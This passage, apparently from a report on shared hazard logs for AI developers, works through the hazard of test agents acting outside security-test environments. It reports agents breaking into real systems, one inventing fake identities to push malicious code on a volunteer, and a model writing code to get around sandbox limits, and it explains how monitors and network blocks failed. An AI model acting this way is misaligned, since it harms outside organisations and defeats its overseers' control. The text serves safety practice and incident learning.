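| Readers | Engineers who build and test the systems | Mainly compliance staff |
| Content | Failed tests, disagreements and rejected controls | Almost every control is "working" |
| Releases | Some entries delay or restrict a release | Staff update entries after the decision |
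| Closure requests | The custodian rejects some | The custodian accepts them all |
| Control owners | They can explain how their control might fail | Some don't know that they own one |

None of these signs is conclusive. A developer may edit many entries before an audit because it has just released a model. The signs work best as questions for a conversation. If the assessor turned them into a published score, members would soon learn to stage disagreements. Britain's rail regulator, ORR, intends people to use its own scale of risk management in the same way. *The Risk Management Maturity Model* (2019) describes five levels, from "ad hoc" to "excellence", and covers staff beliefs and behaviour as well as written processes. ORR states that the model is not an audit tool.

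### Whether a common list would give everyone the same blind spots

A log that members use every day could still make them worse at finding new hazards. If six developers begin every search with the same 400 entries, they may all look in the same places. If they searched independently, each developer would miss more hazards, but the group as a whole might miss fewer.

Separate searches can find risks that a single search would miss. Potts and colleagues compared two workshops that used different methods and different staff. One identified 61 risks and the other 72, but each found fewer than half of the other's risks. Neither list overlapped much with the risks that the clinics had already found through investigations, interviews and board meetings. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods. If the second group had started with the first group's list, it might have spent much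 of its time discussing those 61 risks.

But AI developers can share blind spots without sharing a log, since most of their safety policies already cover the same few areas. A shared log can also widen each developer's search. In the example of A and B, if the two compared lists, A would learn of 18 hazards it had missed and B would learn of 33. Nobody has compared AI developers that share a log with developers that don't, so it is unknown whether this gain outweighs the loss of variety.

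Members can keep most of the benefit of both independent searches and a shared log by searching first and reading the log afterwards. Before a major release, a team could spend two days looking for hazards without the log, send its list to the custodian, and then open the log to look for anything it had missed. The custodian could use these separate lists for the completeness estimate, which would be worthless if every team had started from the same entries.

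People who use the log every week will remember much of it, so some searchers should come from outside. A fraud investigator or a hospital pharmacist may think of ways an agent could cause harm that would not occur to someone who has spent years testing language models. Members could also use different methods, with one team holding a workshop and another applying STPA. If outsiders keep finding serious hazards that no member has entered, the members probably share a blind spot, and the custodian should ask members to search that area again.

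## A worked example: one hazard at three developers

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers discovered that they had all missed the same problem. During security tests, their agents had acted on computers outside the test environment. Developers run these tests before release to see how well a model can hack. The agent attacks practice computers, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and staff switch off some of its normal safeguards to measure its full ability.

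### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's test agents were supposed to have no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in training first got onto the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed forbidden access in late May. The managers who later led the response didn't know how significant this was. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident, closed a known weakness and later rebuilt the service. Security tests resumed, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

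Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not yet know which model was responsible. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to identify the model, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident.

That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations, which Anthropic notified on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

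Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, built the environments for these tests. It had left internet access on, although the models were told there was none. In one scenario, the made-up target company also shared its name with a real website. OpenAI (2026) dates Irregular's warning about OpenAI's models to 29 July. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model had also compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's tests. So one tester's mistake exposed at least three developers to the same hazard.

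The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its test agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented fake identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

All four organisations changed how they work. Anthropic set out most of its changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and Irregular described its own in *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

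| Organisation | Weakness it reported | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on these tests | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, and a rule that responders pause a run if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |
| Anthropic | It relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment | Software that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person, plus checks that outside testers should make before each evaluation |
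| Irregular | It left internet access on and missed the clash of names | More manual review of what agents do, and a team to challenge its own assumptions |
| AISI | It did not revisit its decision to allow internet access quickly enough as models improved | Live monitoring, finer network controls, and a case-by-case justification for internet access |

In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the same hazard in another internal OpenAI model, which had tried to reach the internet from its test environment.

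Anthropic might have started its search eight weeks earlier if OpenAI had entered a warning in a shared log in late May. But the early signs did not reach the right people even within OpenAI, and the same failure could easily have kept them out of the log.

### The completed entry

The three developers in the rest of this example, A, B and C, are invented. Their details, dates and numbers are illustrative.

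Their entry begins with the condition "An agent taking a security test can act on computers outside the test environment without anyone stopping it." The shorter "Agents in our test environment can reach outside systems" would not suit tests like AISI's, where staff let agents reach the internet and the danger is what the agents do there.

On 1 June, five months after A's first report, the main part of the entry reads as follows.

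| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard number | H-0112 |
| Capability it depends on | Finding and exploiting security flaws without help |
| People at risk | Owners and users of any computer the agent can reach |
| Origin | A near miss at A and an incident at B |
| Causes | A network left open by mistake, an unknown flaw in the test environment, a practice target with a real company's name, a task with no solution inside the environment |
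| Accident 1 | A company loses confidential data (severity band 1, by the members' agreed equivalent) |
| Accident 2 | A hospital's computers fail and patients get treatment too late (band 2, 1 to 9 deaths) |
| Accident 3 | Malicious code spreads through widely used software and stops emergency services (band 3, 10 to 999 deaths) |

The controls are close to those that the real organisations adopted.

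| Control | Owner | State on 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Network block that allows only approved connections | Each developer's network team | Working at A and B, in place for C's current model |
| Live monitor that ends a run and alerts a person | Each developer's security team | Working at A, untested at B, planned at C |
| Written limits in every test's instructions | Each developer's evaluation team | Working at all three |
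| Check of the network and target names before each run | The outside tester that B and C use | Working since 19 March |
| Check that every task has a solution inside the environment | Each developer's evaluation team | Working at A, planned at B and C |
| Telling the agent that it has no internet access | None | Rejected |

The members rejected the last control because it's a statement about the environment that may be false. Anthropic now recommends an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", which still makes sense if somebody has left the network on.

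Each developer rates its own likelihood from a search of old test records, made before the new controls.

| Developer | Runs in which an agent acted outside | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 20,000 reviewed | 1 in 20,000 |
| B | 3 in 10,000 reviewed | About 1 in 3,300 |
| C | 2 in 30,000 reviewed | 1 in 15,000 |

B's rate is six times A's, but with so few events the difference could be due to chance. The custodian therefore asks how each company searched before suggesting that B copy A's methods.

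The applicability table covers each developer's current model (Model 1) and its next one (Model 2). The agent should have no internet access in a "sealed" test, but may use the internet to download tools in an "open" test.

| Developer | Model 1, sealed | Model 1, open | Model 2, sealed | Model 2, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Control tested | Control in place | Not yet assessed | Not yet assessed |
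| B | Control in place | Risk accepted until 30 June | Control in place | Not yet assessed |
| C | Control in place | Not applicable | Control planned | Not applicable |

Real results suggest that a finding from one model or set-up could be badly wrong for another. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, the model from that incident took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during a security test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

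### January: A's warning and B's similar report

On 11 January, one of A's agents gets stuck on a sealed test and tries to log in to an outside web server. The login fails, and the run ends. An engineer notices and submits the condition, the setting and the origin that afternoon. The software immediately shows the warning to B and C, marked "unreviewed".

If the log required every field before publication, B and C would have to wait while A investigated, perhaps for weeks. If it accepted only events that caused harm, A would have nothing to submit.

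On 20 January, B reports that an agent attacked a shop's real website during an outside tester's exercise. The tester had left the network on and given its practice target the shop's name. B suggests a new entry, "Misnamed practice targets". The custodian asks what allowed the agent to attack a real website, and B's answer describes the same condition as A's report. The custodian merges the two reports, lists the name and the open network as causes, and keeps B's original text.

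A log organised by cause would split this hazard into two entries. B might rename the target and consider the problem solved, while A would have no reason to check the names in its own tests.

The first account of a cause can also change. In July, Anthropic contrasted its incidents, in which models used an open connection, with OpenAI's, in which models exploited an unknown flaw. It considered its own closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. If the entry is based on the condition, the log only needs to add this cause, rather than move the entry out of "configuration mistakes".

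### February and March: C's "not applicable"

On 3 February, C asks to mark all its configurations "not applicable", because its test agents have no internet access. The custodian leaves them at "not yet assessed" and asks for evidence.

C replies that it searched 12,000 runs and found none in which an agent acted outside its test environment. The custodian asks how C chose those runs and learns that C left out every test by its outside tester, because those tests are sealed under the contract. C widens the search to 30,000 runs and, on 2 March, reports two in which an agent got into somebody else's computer, which neither owner had noticed.

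Anthropic had a similar experience. Its first search missed a set of test records that also involved internet access. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff found these records, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

The custodian accepts C's "not applicable" for open tests because C never runs them. If members could set their own statuses, C would probably have marked the sealed tests "not applicable" too and never looked at the other 18,000 runs.

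C then emails the outside tester, asking it to check the network and the target names before every run. A manager at the tester first asks for a list of the addresses that C's agents may contact, which C had forgotten to send, and then accepts the control on 19 March. The control stays at "proposed" until that date. If the email had been enough to mark the control as working, C would have relied on a check that the tester could not yet make.

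Also in March, B decides to continue its open tests although nobody has tested its live monitor. The shared log shows "risk accepted", with 30 June as the end date.

### April and May: A asks to close the entry

Developer A wants to show that its network block and live monitor work together. Ordinary test runs would be almost useless for this because agents so rarely try to leave. Irregular reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer with no controls would have about a 97% chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs.

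A therefore designs trials that tempt the agent to leave the test environment. Each task is impossible to solve from inside, and A places one of its own computers just outside as a decoy. A has good reason to expect impossible tasks to tempt the agent. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its test had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks its agents discussed with each other during the Hugging Face incident.

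Before starting, A sets a target of fewer than 1 failure in 100 trials. It also runs ten trials with the controls off, on a network that contains only the decoy. Agents attack the decoy in four of the ten, which confirms that it is reachable and tempting.

In April, A runs 300 trials of Model 1 in the sealed setting, with the controls on. Agents try to reach the decoy in 120 of them, and the controls stop every attempt. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is probably below 1% of such trials, so A meets its target. But the controls faced only 120 attempts, so they could still fail in up to about 2.5% of attempts. A records both figures.

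On 6 May, A asks to close its part of the entry for both sealed and open tests, because the same monitor runs in each. Several members rely on similar controls, so the custodian asks the independent assessor to check. The assessor repeats 30 of the trials, chooses some new tasks, and accepts the evidence for sealed tests only.

In open tests, the network block has to let agents connect to outside systems, so A relies on the monitor alone to distinguish a download from an attack. A has not tested whether the monitor can do this. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed one of its incidents because the model's reasoning led them to treat the outside world as a simulation.

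On 18 May, the custodian changes A's status for Model 1 in sealed tests to "control tested". If the whole entry had a single status, A's result would have closed the entry for open tests too. All 19 actions that AISI reported happened in tests with internet access.

### June to September: a new model reopens the entry

B's decision to accept the risk expires on 30 June. The person accountable has to decide again, and B is now preparing to test Model 2, which is much better at hacking. B stops its open tests until it has tested the monitor. Without an end date, B might have applied its March decision to Model 2, which did not exist in March. AISI acknowledges a similar mistake over internet access, which it had judged acceptable for earlier generations of models.

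On 6 July, A starts using Model 2 in its sealed tests. The software marks the controls as "unconfirmed" for the new model and gives that configuration the status "control in place", which reopens A's part of the entry. The software also notifies B, which has copied A's network block and cited the May result in its own test plan.

A's network team wants to carry the old evidence over to Model 2, since nobody has changed the block. A's head of testing refuses to approve this because Model 2 may find a way round the block that Model 1 missed. OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in its test environment after OpenAI had tested and validated it.

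The old trials may also miss new kinds of behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described pausing internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. A therefore adds longer tasks to its trials.

On 24 August, A finishes 300 trials of Model 2, and agents reach the decoy in two of them. The true failure rate could be as high as about 2.1%, so A has missed its target. If A had carried over the May result, the entry would still show a tested control.

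A stops testing Model 2 and repairs the block by 10 September. The network team proposes another 300 trials and wants to submit only those results. The log also keeps the August run, so other members can see that the block needed a repair and what kind of trial exposed the gap. A can't close the entry just because it has repaired the block. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents regained internet access within days of a repair. On 30 September, A's status for Model 2 is still "control in place", with new trials due in October.

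### What the entry cost and what the developers learned

Over the nine months, the work on H-0112 takes 325 hours, excluding the engineering work to build the controls.

| Work | Custodian | Assessor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and merging | 6 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Searching old test records | 2 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 45 |
| Agreeing on controls and recording them | 8 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
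| A's first trials and closure request | 10 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| A's trials of Model 2 | 6 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Regular reviews and reading updates | 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total hours | 40 | 20 | 163 | 40 | 62 |

Careful developers would search their records and test their controls even if they kept separate logs. Sharing adds about 120 hours, which includes all of the custodian's and assessor's time and the time members spend reporting, recording controls and reading updates. The custodian could not give every hazard this much attention. At 40 hours per entry, a staff of six working on nothing else could manage about 190 entries in nine months, fewer than half of a 400-entry log.

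A learns from B that a practice target can share a real company's name. It checks its tests and finds two such names. The assessor also shows A that its evidence for sealed tests does not cover open ones, a gap A's staff had missed.

In August, B learns that the network block it copied has a gap, and closes the gap before any of its agents finds the same way out. With only its own log, B would not have known about A's trials or had a reason to repeat them.

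C learns that it has the hazard. A contract had described its tests as sealed, a search had found nothing, and neither of the companies its agents had entered had complained.
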